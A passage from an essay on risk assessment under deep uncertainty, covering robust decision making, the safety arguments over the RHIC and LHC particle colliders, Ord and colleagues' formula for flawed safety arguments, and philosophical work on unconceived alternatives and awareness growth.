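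The last criterion is interference with complex systems in balance, such as ecosystems or the atmosphere, which people may be unable to restore. It is the hardest to apply, because everything people burn or spray enters the atmosphere, and Hansson accepts that such systems can withstand some disturbances. In 1930 a regulator could have known that leaked CFCs would enter the air, but had no way to tell whether the atmosphere could withstand a million tonnes of them.

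Together the criteria would have picked out CFCs, which is encouraging, but also much of the recombinant DNA research that turned out to be harmless. Such false alarms are acceptable if the response is to study or contain the product, but always responding with a ban would mean losing the benefits of harmless technologies.

Polywater is a harder test. In the 1960s Soviet chemists reported that water condensed in very thin glass tubes became a thick liquid with unusual freezing and boiling points. If polywater could really have replaced ordinary water, as the letter in *Nature* warned, it would have met all four criteria more clearly than CFCs did. Yet Hansson uses it as an example of a warning that people were right to disregard. By 1973 even the Soviet chemists had accepted that their samples were ordinary water with impurities.

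This does not quite refute the criteria, because Hansson designed them for dangers that nobody can name, and the danger in the letter was a specific one. It does show that the criteria measure how much a danger would matter, not how likely it is to be real. Gardiner's condition that outcomes must be realistic is meant to deal with this. But many chemists took polywater seriously in 1969, so a committee might well have judged the danger realistic. A better argument, already available then, was that water has been touching quartz sand for billions of years, and if it turned into polywater so easily, the oceans would probably have changed long ago.

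Working with tiny sealed samples also offered a way to learn more at little risk, much as containment did for biologists after Asilomar. But anyone who believed that a single drop could convert the sea would have needed the seals to be very reliable.

### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, the California research institute where Ellsberg had worked, developed a method for what they call deep uncertainty. This is a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described the method, robust decision making, in a book in 2003. Analysts usually follow these steps:

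1. They start with a plan and agree on what would count as failure.
2. They run the plan through computer models hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time.
3. They look for what the failures have in common.
4. They change the plan so that it fails less often, and choose signals that will tell people when to revise it.
5. They compare the plans and let the decision-makers weigh what each one gives up.

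The method turns the usual question around. Instead of first asking how likely severe harm is, analysts ask how likely it would have to be for a different plan to be better. The table of refrigerant options shows why this helps. Leave out minor harm, and let *q* be the chance of severe harm. The expected values are then

release = 100 − 1,100*q*

trial = 70 − 150*q*

withhold = 0

Release is best if *q* is below about 3%, the trial is best if it is between about 3% and 47%, and withholding is best if it is higher. Two experts who put the chance at 5% and 40% can therefore agree on the trial without settling their dispute.

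In 2010 Lempert and David Groves reported applying their method to the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to an area east of Los Angeles. The agency had a long-term plan but did not know how climate change would affect its supplies. They found that the plan could become very expensive under three conditions: much less rain fell, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground to refill the aquifer.

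Allowing the agency to revise the plan as conditions changed eliminated most of the high-cost results. Lempert and Groves also tested a plan in which the agency expanded groundwater storage and water recycling early, and invested in efficiency and storm water capture if it saw shortages coming. That plan eliminated somewhat more of the high-cost results.

These results are counts of simulated futures, so they do not show how much the agency reduced its actual risk. If the analysts had included more or fewer dry futures, the counts would have been different. The results also depend on the agency acting on the signals, which may be harder than writing them into a plan.

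Running a model many times does not make up for what its builders left out. The ozone models of the early 1980s lacked the chemical reactions on polar clouds, so a thousand runs with different emissions would still not have predicted the ozone hole over Antarctica. Monitoring for warning signals can catch problems that such models miss, because the signals may respond to causes that nobody has modelled. For example, a water agency can act when its reserves run low even if it did not predict the cause.

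Collingridge wanted decisions that people could correct, and robust decision making is a practical way to design them. Its weakness, which CFCs exposed, is that a signal may come too late to act on. By the time the readings at Halley Bay showed the loss of ozone, long-lived CFCs had been building up in the air for decades.

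## Particle colliders and the chance that a safety argument is wrong, 1999 to 2008

Warning signals are no help if the first accident would destroy the Earth. In 1999 some people feared such an accident at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a new machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. It would smash gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. That July, *Scientific American* printed a letter from a reader who asked whether the collider might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied and mentioned a different speculative danger, which he compared to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. A British newspaper soon ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". The laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger.

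### Strange matter

The protons and neutrons in ordinary matter consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. Strange matter would also contain a third kind, the strange quark. Nobody has found any, but some theorists think it could be more stable than ordinary matter, at least in large amounts. Physicists call a small lump of it a strangelet. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, describe how one might consume the Earth:

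1. A collision makes a strangelet with a negative charge, moving slowly enough to come to rest nearby without breaking up.
2. It attracts a nucleus, which has a positive charge, and absorbs it.
3. The strangelet is now positive, but it captures electrons until it is negative again, and then absorbs another nucleus.
4. When it weighs about a third of a billionth of a gram, it sinks to the centre of the Earth. It might go on growing until the whole planet is a ball of strange matter about 100 metres in radius.

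A strangelet with a positive stable charge would be harmless because, like any nucleus, it would gather a cloud of electrons, which would keep other nuclei away.

### Reassurance from theory and from the sky

The four reviewers, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, published a revised version of their findings as *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They argued that a disaster required four unlikely things to be true at once. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it, called strangelets, would have to last long enough to do harm, their stable charge would have to be negative, and the collider would have to be able to make them. The last seemed especially doubtful. The reviewers compared it to making an ice cube in a furnace, because strangelets are cold and the collisions are extremely hot.

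The reviewers also estimated the probability that a dangerous strangelet would form. Measurements at lower energies suggested that each proton or neutron added to a clump makes it about 50 times less likely to form, and the reviewers assumed that each strange quark makes it about five times less likely. A dangerous strangelet as heavy as 20 protons would then appear about once in 10⁴⁶ collisions, and RHIC would produce only 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. But this estimate extended a model of ordinary nuclei to an object nobody had seen, and the reviewers admitted that something so unlikely was hard to model.

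Other evidence came from cosmic rays, fast nuclei that arrive from space. The Moon has no atmosphere to block them and has plenty of iron on its surface. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that iron nuclei had struck iron there about 10²⁸ times in five billion years without turning the Moon into strange matter.

This argument has a gap. At RHIC two nuclei collide head-on, so anything they produce may be almost at rest. On the Moon a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, and the debris keeps moving at close to the speed of light. A strangelet made there would probably break up before it could stop and start absorbing nuclei.

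Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, some of which meet nearly head-on. A slow strangelet from such a collision would drift until a new star swept it up, and the star would eventually explode. Astronomers see about five exploding stars per thousand years in a typical galaxy, which limits how often this can happen. That limit puts the chance of disaster at RHIC below 2 in a billion per year, or 2 in 100 million over ten years.

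Jaffe and colleagues found a gap in this argument too. A strangelet might survive for a fraction of a second, long enough to start growing at Brookhaven, but one made in space would decay millions of years before it reached a star. The Moon argument does not have this problem, but it depends on assumptions about the strangelet's speed. Neither limit would rule out a strangelet that was both slow at RHIC and short-lived. The reviewers thought this combination contrived, but conceded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit". Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found other ways the limits could fail, though none of them weakened the theoretical case for safety.

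### What the bounds were worth

The bound depended heavily on which natural collisions people accepted as similar enough to those at RHIC. Each bound in the table covers ten years of operation, and the last column multiplies it by a world population of 6 billion.

| Evidence | Bound on the chance of disaster | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron on iron, lower energy | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
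| Stars, heavy nuclei, RHIC energy | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Moon, heavy nuclei on iron, lower energy | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon, iron on iron, RHIC energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon, heavy nuclei on iron, RHIC energy | None | 6 billion |

Adrian Kent, the physicist who had looked for the origin of Compton's three in a million, did this multiplication for several of the bounds. De Rújula, who led a panel for CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, called it "absurd". It would be absurd as a forecast, because a bound is only an upper limit, and Kent stresses that the true risk may well be zero. If the risk were any higher than the bound, people should have seen the effects elsewhere. But anyone who relies on the bound alone has to be willing to go ahead even if the risk is as high as the bound. Kent doubted that the government would have approved RHIC if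 it had been certain to kill 120 people.

Dar and colleagues had also written that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". At a risk of 2 in a billion per year, the expected number of disasters over that period is one.

The first version of the Brookhaven review contained a similar mistake. Its least favourable bounds at the time were ten times weaker than those in the table, and the reviewers described even 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed at how this happened. Suppose the chance of disaster at RHIC is *q*. On the reviewers' most cautious assumptions, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000*q* dangerous strangelets on the Moon, so

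chance that the Moon survives = e^(−10,000*q*)

The Moon had practically no chance of surviving if *q* is close to 1, but a 37% chance if *q* is 1 in 10,000. Its survival therefore rules out a likely disaster but is weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000.

After Kent's criticism the reviewers withdrew the phrase, declined to say what level of risk was acceptable, and relied on theory. By then, as Kent understood it, the American government had authorised the experiments based partly on the first version. He knew of no attempt to seek approval again, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original. The first version had also included the theoretical argument, so the approval did not depend only on the faulty claims. But the public had heard that the astronomical evidence alone was enough to show the experiments were safe.

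Kent wanted people to agree on an acceptable risk before an experiment and to involve experts with no stake in it. He started from a British standard for nuclear waste, which in effect allows at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. Scaling that standard to the death of everyone on Earth gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, and counting future generations might lower it to 10⁻²². Some at Brookhaven and CERN preferred to compare colliders with asteroids, which have perhaps a one-in-a-billion chance of wiping out humanity each year. Kent replied that a natural risk does not justify adding an avoidable one.

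Kent accepted that the benefits of research might justify a looser limit than his. But a limit near 10⁻¹⁵ is far below every bound in the table, so physicists could meet it only by relying on theory. He chose not to discuss how far to trust that theory.

### A formula for flawed arguments

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, took up that question. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens, and A that the argument for safety is sound. A catastrophe can happen in two ways: with a sound argument, because something improbable occurred, or with an unsound one. Adding the two gives

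P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true, and it is the only one of these quantities that a safety report normally supplies. Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the reader thinks a catastrophe unlikely, and again says 1 in 1,000. Then

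P(X) = 1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000 + 1/1,000 × 1/1,000

which is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. The same applies when an expert calls a disaster impossible, as Bethe did with atmospheric ignition, because that only makes P(X|A) zero.

Allowing for a possible flaw in an argument can also lower an estimate, as it would if disaster had been judged almost certain. It raises the estimate here because almost any other figure is higher than one in a billion. For everyday risks, the correction is too small to matter.

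### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into theory, model and calculation. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, an astronomer might start from Newton's theory of gravity. The model specifies which bodies to include and where they are, and the calculation works out their paths. If T, M and C mean that each part is good enough for the purpose, then

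P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

Theories, models and calculations have all failed before. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was incomplete because nobody yet knew about radioactivity. The Castle Bravo designers used a model that left out a reaction existing theory could describe. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft through a calculation error in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

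"Probing the Improbable" had to borrow error rates from other fields. One analysis of medical journals estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

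These figures make it hard to believe that any long argument has only a one-in-a-billion chance of error, though none of them measures how often physicists misjudge a disaster. Dar and colleagues used about 30 steps in their argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times their upper bound on the chance of a disaster in a year.

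### The missing number

The formula also needs P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound. Ord and colleagues chose 1 in 1,000 for illustration and admit that nobody has much idea of the right value for a real collider. Yet the answer depends almost entirely on it. Keeping the other figures the same gives:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound | Overall chance |
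|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |

To estimate the chance of disaster if the safety argument is wrong, one can ask what someone would believe about the collider without the safety report. They would probably still doubt that strange matter exists, or that collisions so hot could produce it. An arithmetic error by Dar and colleagues would not make either more likely.

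Many mistakes are also harmless. Kent's own paper accidentally doubled one of the Brookhaven bounds. He did not correct the error until 2015, but it did not affect his argument. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a more serious flaw. People could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The two corrected for this using estimates of when planets form, and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues cite this as proof that experts can miss a flaw in an important safety argument, though correcting this flaw did not change the conclusion.

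The estimated risk therefore depends heavily on what "sound" means. If it means that every step is correct, long arguments are often unsound, but most of their errors do not make a catastrophe more likely. If it means that no error is large enough to overturn the conclusion, unsound arguments are rarer and more alarming. Dosing errors and copying mistakes are evidence about the first kind of failure, so combining their frequency with a P(X|not A) suited to the second would exaggerate the danger.

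Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN was about to start. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound. With 6.5 billion people alive, P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is unsound, would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought this too bold to assume without a substantive argument. The assumption does not seem very bold if "unsound" includes every small slip, but they were right that CERN's safety report offered no argument for it.

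### Does the formula prove too much?

One objection is that no argument is perfectly reliable, so by the same reasoning nobody can show that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a plausible mechanism by which it would, so *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world and the two risks cancel. This is Hansson's asymmetry test, which he used to dismiss the danger of a second bridge to Denmark.

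The reply is less decisive for colliders. Kent notes that basic physics has a small chance of leading to a discovery that saves a great many lives, so leaving a collider switched off may do harm that nobody can estimate either. The collider differs from the pencil because someone has described a mechanism for harm. The polywater case showed that such a mechanism can be imaginary, but physicists can check one that has been described. Ord and colleagues asked for more checking of the LHC and did not claim to have shown that it was too dangerous to run.

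They also apply the formula to themselves. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and readers should simply believe the report's one in a billion. The other 10% still counts:

0.9 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1/10,000,000

Even a reader who seriously doubts the method should therefore raise the estimate a hundredfold, provided the figure of one in a million was reasonable.

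### When a second argument helps

A second argument can greatly reduce the doubt. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But a mistaken assumption that they share can defeat both, just as a single cause can disable the two valves in a reactor.

Kent had raised this problem about Brookhaven. Physicists could learn from the Moon only by making assumptions about how strangelets form, move and break up. If their theory of strangelets was badly wrong, the evidence from the Moon might be unreliable too.

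The main worry about the LHC was black holes. The Brookhaven reviewers had found gravity far too weak to make one at RHIC. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's grounds for ruling out black holes at accelerators of the time. If space has extra dimensions, gravity might be much stronger at very short distances. According to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), CERN's 2003 safety report relied on the expectation that any such black hole would evaporate at once. Stephen Hawking had predicted this evaporation in the 1970s, and nearly all physicists believed in it, but nobody had observed it.

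Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, therefore asked what would happen if it were wrong. Their case has several layers:

1. Black holes made from quarks should be able to decay back into quarks, even apart from Hawking's calculation.
2. If they are stable, most should start with an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made charged ones too, and these would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, which are still here.
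3. Stable black holes without a charge could fly through the Earth when cosmic rays make them, while some slow ones from the LHC might stay. But white dwarfs, the dense remains of burnt-out stars, would stop even fast ones. Any black hole that could consume the Earth before the Sun dies would have destroyed white dwarfs much sooner, yet astronomers see many that are over a billion years old.

The third layer depends on the distance at which the extra dimensions stop strengthening gravity. If it is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow too slowly to harm the Earth during the Sun's lifetime. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would already have destroyed white dwarfs that still exist. These ranges overlap, so every possible distance is covered by at least one of the two arguments. Wherever Giddings and Mangano were unsure, they assumed the worse case, which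 was the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in a star. Neutron stars, which are denser than white dwarfs, provided a further check, though it depended on what the most energetic cosmic rays consist of.

These layers support one another better than the Brookhaven arguments did. A black hole would lose its charge through a quantum process much like the one that makes it evaporate, so if physicists are wrong about evaporation, they are probably wrong about the loss of charge too. The black holes would then stay charged, and the survival of the Earth and the Sun would count as evidence of safety. The second layer is therefore probably stronger if the first one fails. The third layer needs neither process, because it relies mostly on how matter falls towards a heavy object.

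However, the layers are not fully independent. The same two physicists worked out both the white dwarf argument and how black holes would grow inside the Earth, using much of the same mathematics. Johnson adds that the argument depended on eight particular white dwarfs. Mangano was also one of the five people who wrote CERN's new safety report, four of whom worked at CERN. Ord and colleagues recommended that other people repeat the calculations and that a "red team" try to show that the danger was real.

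In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth, and 10³¹ in the visible universe. Unlike most safety tests, this evidence also covers dangers nobody has thought of, because anything the collisions might produce has already occurred many times in nature. The exception is a danger that arises only when the products are slow. To check for such a danger, physicists had to know what they were looking for.

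Strangelets were still a concern because the LHC would also collide lead nuclei. When Dar and colleagues applied their star argument to those collisions, the safety margin was about 50,000 times smaller than at RHIC, which works out to an upper bound on the risk of about 1 in 10,000 per year. By 2008, Ellis and colleagues had better evidence, but physicists had obtained it by running RHIC, whose own safety had been in dispute. RHIC's collisions had produced particles in the proportions expected from matter at 1.6 trillion degrees. The LHC's collisions would be at least as hot, with protons and neutrons more thinly spread, and both conditions made strangelets less likely.

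No court weighed these arguments. Opponents sued in Hawaii to stop the LHC, but in 2008 the judge ruled that the court had no jurisdiction. The collider started that September and has not harmed the Earth, but that outcome was to be expected whether the risk was one in a million or zero.

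## Reasoning about possibilities nobody has thought of, since 2006

Ord and colleagues' formula needed the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is unsound, which nobody could supply. "Unsound" covers every possible flaw, including those no physicist has imagined, so there is no definite basis for a calculation. The same problem arises whenever people use probabilities without being sure that they have listed everything that could happen. In 2006 the American philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that even the best scientists are usually in this position. Philosophers and economists have since proposed rules for reasoning under these conditions.

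### Adding "something else" to the list

Probability theory starts from a complete list of outcomes, whose probabilities add up to 1. An outcome missing from the list has no probability, not even zero. Evidence cannot give it one, because the standard rule for learning from evidence (Bayes' rule) only moves probability between outcomes already on the list.

Suppose the refrigerator firm's new machines keep breaking down, and its engineers can think of two causes. They give worn seals a probability of 0.6 and faulty motors 0.4. Then they open a broken machine and find brown gum in the pipes. Worn seals would produce gum perhaps 1 time in 1,000, and faulty motors 1 time in 10,000. Multiplying gives

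worn seals = 0.6 × 1/1,000 = 0.0006

faulty motors = 0.4 × 1/10,000 = 0.00004

The first figure is 15 times the second, so the engineers should now be 94% sure that the seals are to blame. But gum would be very surprising under either explanation, so an outsider would suspect a third. The actual cause, which nobody had listed, is that the gas is slowly turning the lubricating oil into gum.

In 1970 the American philosopher Abner Shimony suggested adding a catch-all, a hypothesis that means "none of the above". If the engineers give it a probability of 0.1, that leaves 0.54 for the seals and 0.36 for the motors. They then have to estimate the chance of finding gum if the cause is something else. Finding gum raises the catch-all's probability to 99% if they put that chance at one half, but only to 15% if they put it at 1 in 1,000.

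They have no way to choose between these figures. The right one would be an average over all the causes they haven't thought of, which they can't work out without knowing the causes. Choosing a figure after finding the gum is no better, because "something else" can be made to fit any evidence. They can still compare the two causes they know about, since the catch-all leaves the ratio of 15 to 1 unchanged. They can therefore decide which part to replace first, but they can't tell whether replacing it will help.

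Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, doubt that anyone can form an idea of all the other ways the world might be. They accept a more modest "subjective catch-all" that stands only for the kinds of thing a person suspects she has left out. With this, the engineers could add "some chemical reaction we haven't thought of" without claiming to have covered everything. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the original catch-all and argues that standard probability theory needs no amendment. Neither version gives the probability of gum if the cause is something else.

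### Unconceived alternatives

Stanford's book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) was an attack on scientific realism, the view that the most successful scientific theories are at least roughly true. He started from a worry of the French physicist Pierre Duhem, which Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*, quotes: "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" Stanford's argument runs roughly as follows:

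1. Scientists often accept a fundamental theory because they have ruled out its rivals.
2. This is reliable only if they have considered all the serious rivals.
3. In the past they repeatedly missed serious rivals, which fitted the evidence of the time about as well and which later scientists accepted.
4. Today's scientists are not very different in this respect.
5. So there are probably serious rivals to today's fundamental theories that nobody has thought of, and people should not assume that those theories are true.

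His main examples are nineteenth-century theories of heredity, including Darwin's. Lord Kelvin's work on the Sun is also a good example. In 1862 Kelvin ruled out chemical burning as the source of the Sun's heat, settled on gravity, and concluded that the Sun had almost certainly not shone on the Earth for 500 million years. The real source is nuclear fusion, which nobody at the time could have listed as a possibility. Kelvin did add that he might be wrong if there were unknown sources of heat. That caveat covered every possibility he hadn't thought of, but he had no probability to assign to it.

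Critics of the third premise object that individual scientists can fail to think of an idea without science as a whole failing, as Ruhmkorff (2011) reports in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*. Darwin, for example, may have missed an idea that another biologist had already had. The objection seems right for some of the cases, but it doesn't apply to fusion, which no scientist had thought of in 1862.

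The fourth premise is easier to doubt. There are far more scientists now, with better instruments, and any new theory has to fit much more evidence. *Thinning the Jungle of “Unconceived Alternatives”* (2025) describes Stanford as generalising from all fields and all periods of science, and it isn't obvious that failures in early genetics are good evidence about modern chemistry. Stanford would presumably answer that the problem lies in human minds. *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* attributes to him the view that our faculties are "not well-suited to exhausting" the serious possibilities. If so, adding more scientists would help less than one might hope.

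Other realists accept that scientists miss rival theories but deny that this matters so much, because parts of an old theory often survive in its successor. The philosopher Mizrahi applied the argument to Stanford's own view. Philosophers have often failed to think of good objections to their own views, so there are probably good objections to Stanford's view that nobody has thought of, and by his own reasoning he shouldn't believe it. This is a problem for Stanford, but it is no reason to think that scientists have thought of every rival theory.

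### From theories to hazards

Safety assessors often reason in the way Stanford describes. They list the ways a product could do harm, rule them out one by one, and conclude that the product is safe. Chemists approved CFCs in 1930 by ruling out fire and poisoning. The conclusion follows only if the list includes every serious hazard. Engineers had already encountered this difficulty, which they called the completeness problem.

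The historical premise of Stanford's argument is weaker for hazards than for scientific theories. Stanford can cite one fundamental theory after another that scientists later replaced, but nobody has counted how many products turned out to have a serious hazard that their assessors had not thought of. The European Environment Agency's case studies cannot show the proportion, because they include only products that did. They show that assessors have missed such hazards, but not that assessors will probably miss one in the next refrigerant.

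But a risk assessment can suffer more from a hazard nobody has thought of than from a theory nobody has thought of. Engineers still use Newton's physics to build bridges, a century after Einstein replaced it, because it is accurate enough. An assessment of CFCs that omits the ozone layer is accurate enough only for the risks of fire and poisoning.

The reply about science as a whole is also less reassuring here, because a product's assessors are usually a small group working to a deadline, and they may not know what scientists in other fields know. But this problem is easier to fix than the one Stanford had in mind. While nobody could have told Kelvin about fusion, someone outside the group could often have told the assessors about the hazard.

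Some evidence of safety, such as the cosmic-ray evidence for colliders, hardly depends on a list of possible dangers, so Stanford's argument does little to weaken it. Such evidence is rarely available for a new technology, because similar events have not usually occurred in nature.

### When a new possibility appears

Eventually one of the firm's engineers thinks of the oil. Philosophers and economists call it awareness growth when someone comes to consider a possibility they had not thought of before. Bayes' rule doesn't determine what should happen to the old probabilities, which already add up to 1.

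Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that the old possibilities should keep their ratios. If *P* is a person's probability before the discovery and *P⁺* the probability afterwards, then for any two of the old possibilities A and B,

*P⁺*(A) / *P⁺*(B) = *P*(A) / *P*(B)

Go back to the engineers before they found any gum, with 0.6 for the seals and 0.4 for the motors. If they now give the oil 0.2, the other two have to share the remaining 0.8 in the same ratio of 3 to 2:

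worn seals = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

faulty motors = 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

Reverse Bayesianism is so called because it resembles ordinary learning run backwards. If a test later rules out the oil, Bayes' rule scales the probabilities of the other two back up to 0.6 and 0.4. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine whether the oil should get 0.2 or 0.02, so the engineers still have to judge that.

The economists Karni and Vierø derived the rule from assumptions about how a person's choices stay consistent as she becomes aware of more possibilities. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended it to discoveries that also rule out some of the old possibilities. The British philosopher Richard Bradley adopted the rule in a 2017 book as a way of changing one's mind no more than necessary. He distinguished discoveries that add a new possibility from discoveries that split an old one. If the engineers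 realise that seals can wear out through heat or through vibration, those two causes should share the 0.6 probability already assigned to worn seals.

Keeping the ratios is plainly wrong in some cases. In one of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she was working late. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair and are not just friends. Then somebody points out that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday. An affair should now seem less likely compared with friendship, because the party would explain what he saw.

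Similarly, once chemists had thought of reactions on polar clouds, chlorine became a better explanation for the Antarctic ozone loss than changes in the winds, even before the aircraft measurements of 1987.

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, found a deeper problem by comparing two examples. In the first, a guest in a flat hears someone singing in the shower. She knows that Bob, a tenant, lives there with his landlord, and gives each a probability of 0.5 of being the singer. Bob is the only tenant she has thought of, so she also gives 0.5 to "the singer is a tenant". Then she realises there might be another tenant. If she keeps all the old ratios between her probabilities, the landlord and "a tenant" stay at 0.5 each. Bob must also stay equal to the landlord, so he gets 0.5 too, which leaves nothing for the other tenant. A sensible guest would move to something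 like 0.4 for the landlord, 0.4 for Bob and 0.2 for the other tenant.

In the second example, someone is about to toss a fair coin. A spectator gives heads and tails 0.5 each, and thinks that the tails side always shows a lion. She then realises that some coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads should obviously stay at 0.5. Any probability for Stonehenge has to come from the lion alone, so she might give the lion 0.4 and Stonehenge 0.1.

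The probabilities of the landlord and Bob should stay in the same ratio, but those of heads and the lion should not. The two lists of possibilities have the same structure and the same starting probabilities, so a rule that uses only this information will get at least one case wrong.

The difference is where the numbers came from. The spectator's 0.5 for heads rests on what she knows about coins, while the guest's 0.5 for the landlord comes from dividing her belief among the people she could think of. Assessors can ask where their own figures came from. Engineers might estimate that half of all breakdowns are electrical and then think of a new electrical fault. They should revise the estimate if they reached it by counting the faults they could name, but not if it came from repair records.

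Philosophers have not agreed on a replacement. Bradley discussed the objections in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions* (2022). Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, answers Mahtani's cases by separating two steps: people first revise their list of possibilities and only then spread their belief over it. De Canson holds that there is no special step, because each discovery just divides up the catch-all. If the engineers had started with 0.2 for "something else", they could give most of it to the oil, keep a little for further surprises and leave the probabilities for the seals and motors unchanged. Steele and Stefánsson think the ratio should stay the same when the new possibility has no bearing on the comparison, and otherwise "more or less anything goes". That seems the safest of these positions, but it gives an assessor very little guidance.

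### Counting the kinds seen once

All these rules leave open how much probability to give to things that nobody has thought of. When there is a record of past events, an older method gives an answer. The British statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on German codes during the war. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of events

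Suppose the firm has 40 reports of incidents with the new refrigerators, and 12 of them describe a kind of incident that no other report describes. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is then about 12/40, or 0.3.

One can see why by taking the reports out one at a time. Twelve of the 40 are unlike any of the other 39, so each of those twelve would have surprised someone who had read only the rest. There is no reason to expect the next report to be different, so the chance that it will be a surprise is about 12 in 40, or 0.3. With so few reports this estimate is rough, and the true chance could easily be 0.2 or 0.4.

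The method doesn't require anyone to describe the new kind. Some of the Lewis reviewers had used a rougher version of the idea when they were reassured by the lack of unfamiliar near-accidents at reactors.

But the estimate depends on the strong assumptions that incidents are independent and that their mix of causes stays the same. If the firm redesigns the compressor or starts selling in the tropics, its past incidents become a less reliable guide to the next one. The estimate also depends on how finely people sort the incidents. If they call all 40 "equipment failure", no kind occurs only once and the estimate is 0, but if they treat every detail as important, they will find 40 kinds and the estimate will be 1. The firm should at least settle its categories before counting.

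"New" here also means new to the file, so the engineers may already have had the next kind of incident on their list. The method does not measure severity. It would give 0.3 whether the twelve rare incidents were jammed doors or deaths, and the next new kind could be either. Severity would be the most important thing to know in Sornette and colleagues' nuclear records, where a few events caused most of the losses.

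Good-Turing estimates also miss harms that the underlying records would not show, such as the damage CFCs did to the ozone layer. By 1970 refrigerator repairmen had four decades of experience, and probably few faults still surprised them. An estimate based on their records would have been close to zero while the gas was building up in the air.

### Expecting to be surprised

Bradley holds that people can form attitudes only towards propositions they are aware of, which comes close to saying that they can't act on something they aren't aware of. On that view, the engineers assume that the list is complete when they assign 0.6 and 0.4, and the main advice is about what to do when it turns out to be incomplete.

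Mahtani disagrees. If the guest is visiting the flat for the first time, she will be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant. If she is an old friend who has stayed there many times, she will be astonished. The other tenant had not crossed her mind in either case, so the difference must come from some attitude she already had without thinking about it. This argument is convincing for tenants, which are a familiar concept. Mahtani does not claim that it works for radically new concepts, and foreseeing a hazard like the ozone hole may have required some.

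Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can know they are probably missing something without knowing what it is, because they have learned from experience that surprises are more common when a situation is new or complicated. Their main example is a plan to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, which nobody has tried on anything like the necessary scale. To account for unknown possibilities, Steele and Stefánsson would add a column headed "??" to the table of outcomes and give it a probability and a value like any other.

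For instance, suppose the plan is worth 20 on average over the outcomes people have listed, and doing nothing is worth 0. If there is a 10% chance of an outcome that is not on the list, and such an outcome is worth −300 on average, then

value of the plan = 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−300) = −12

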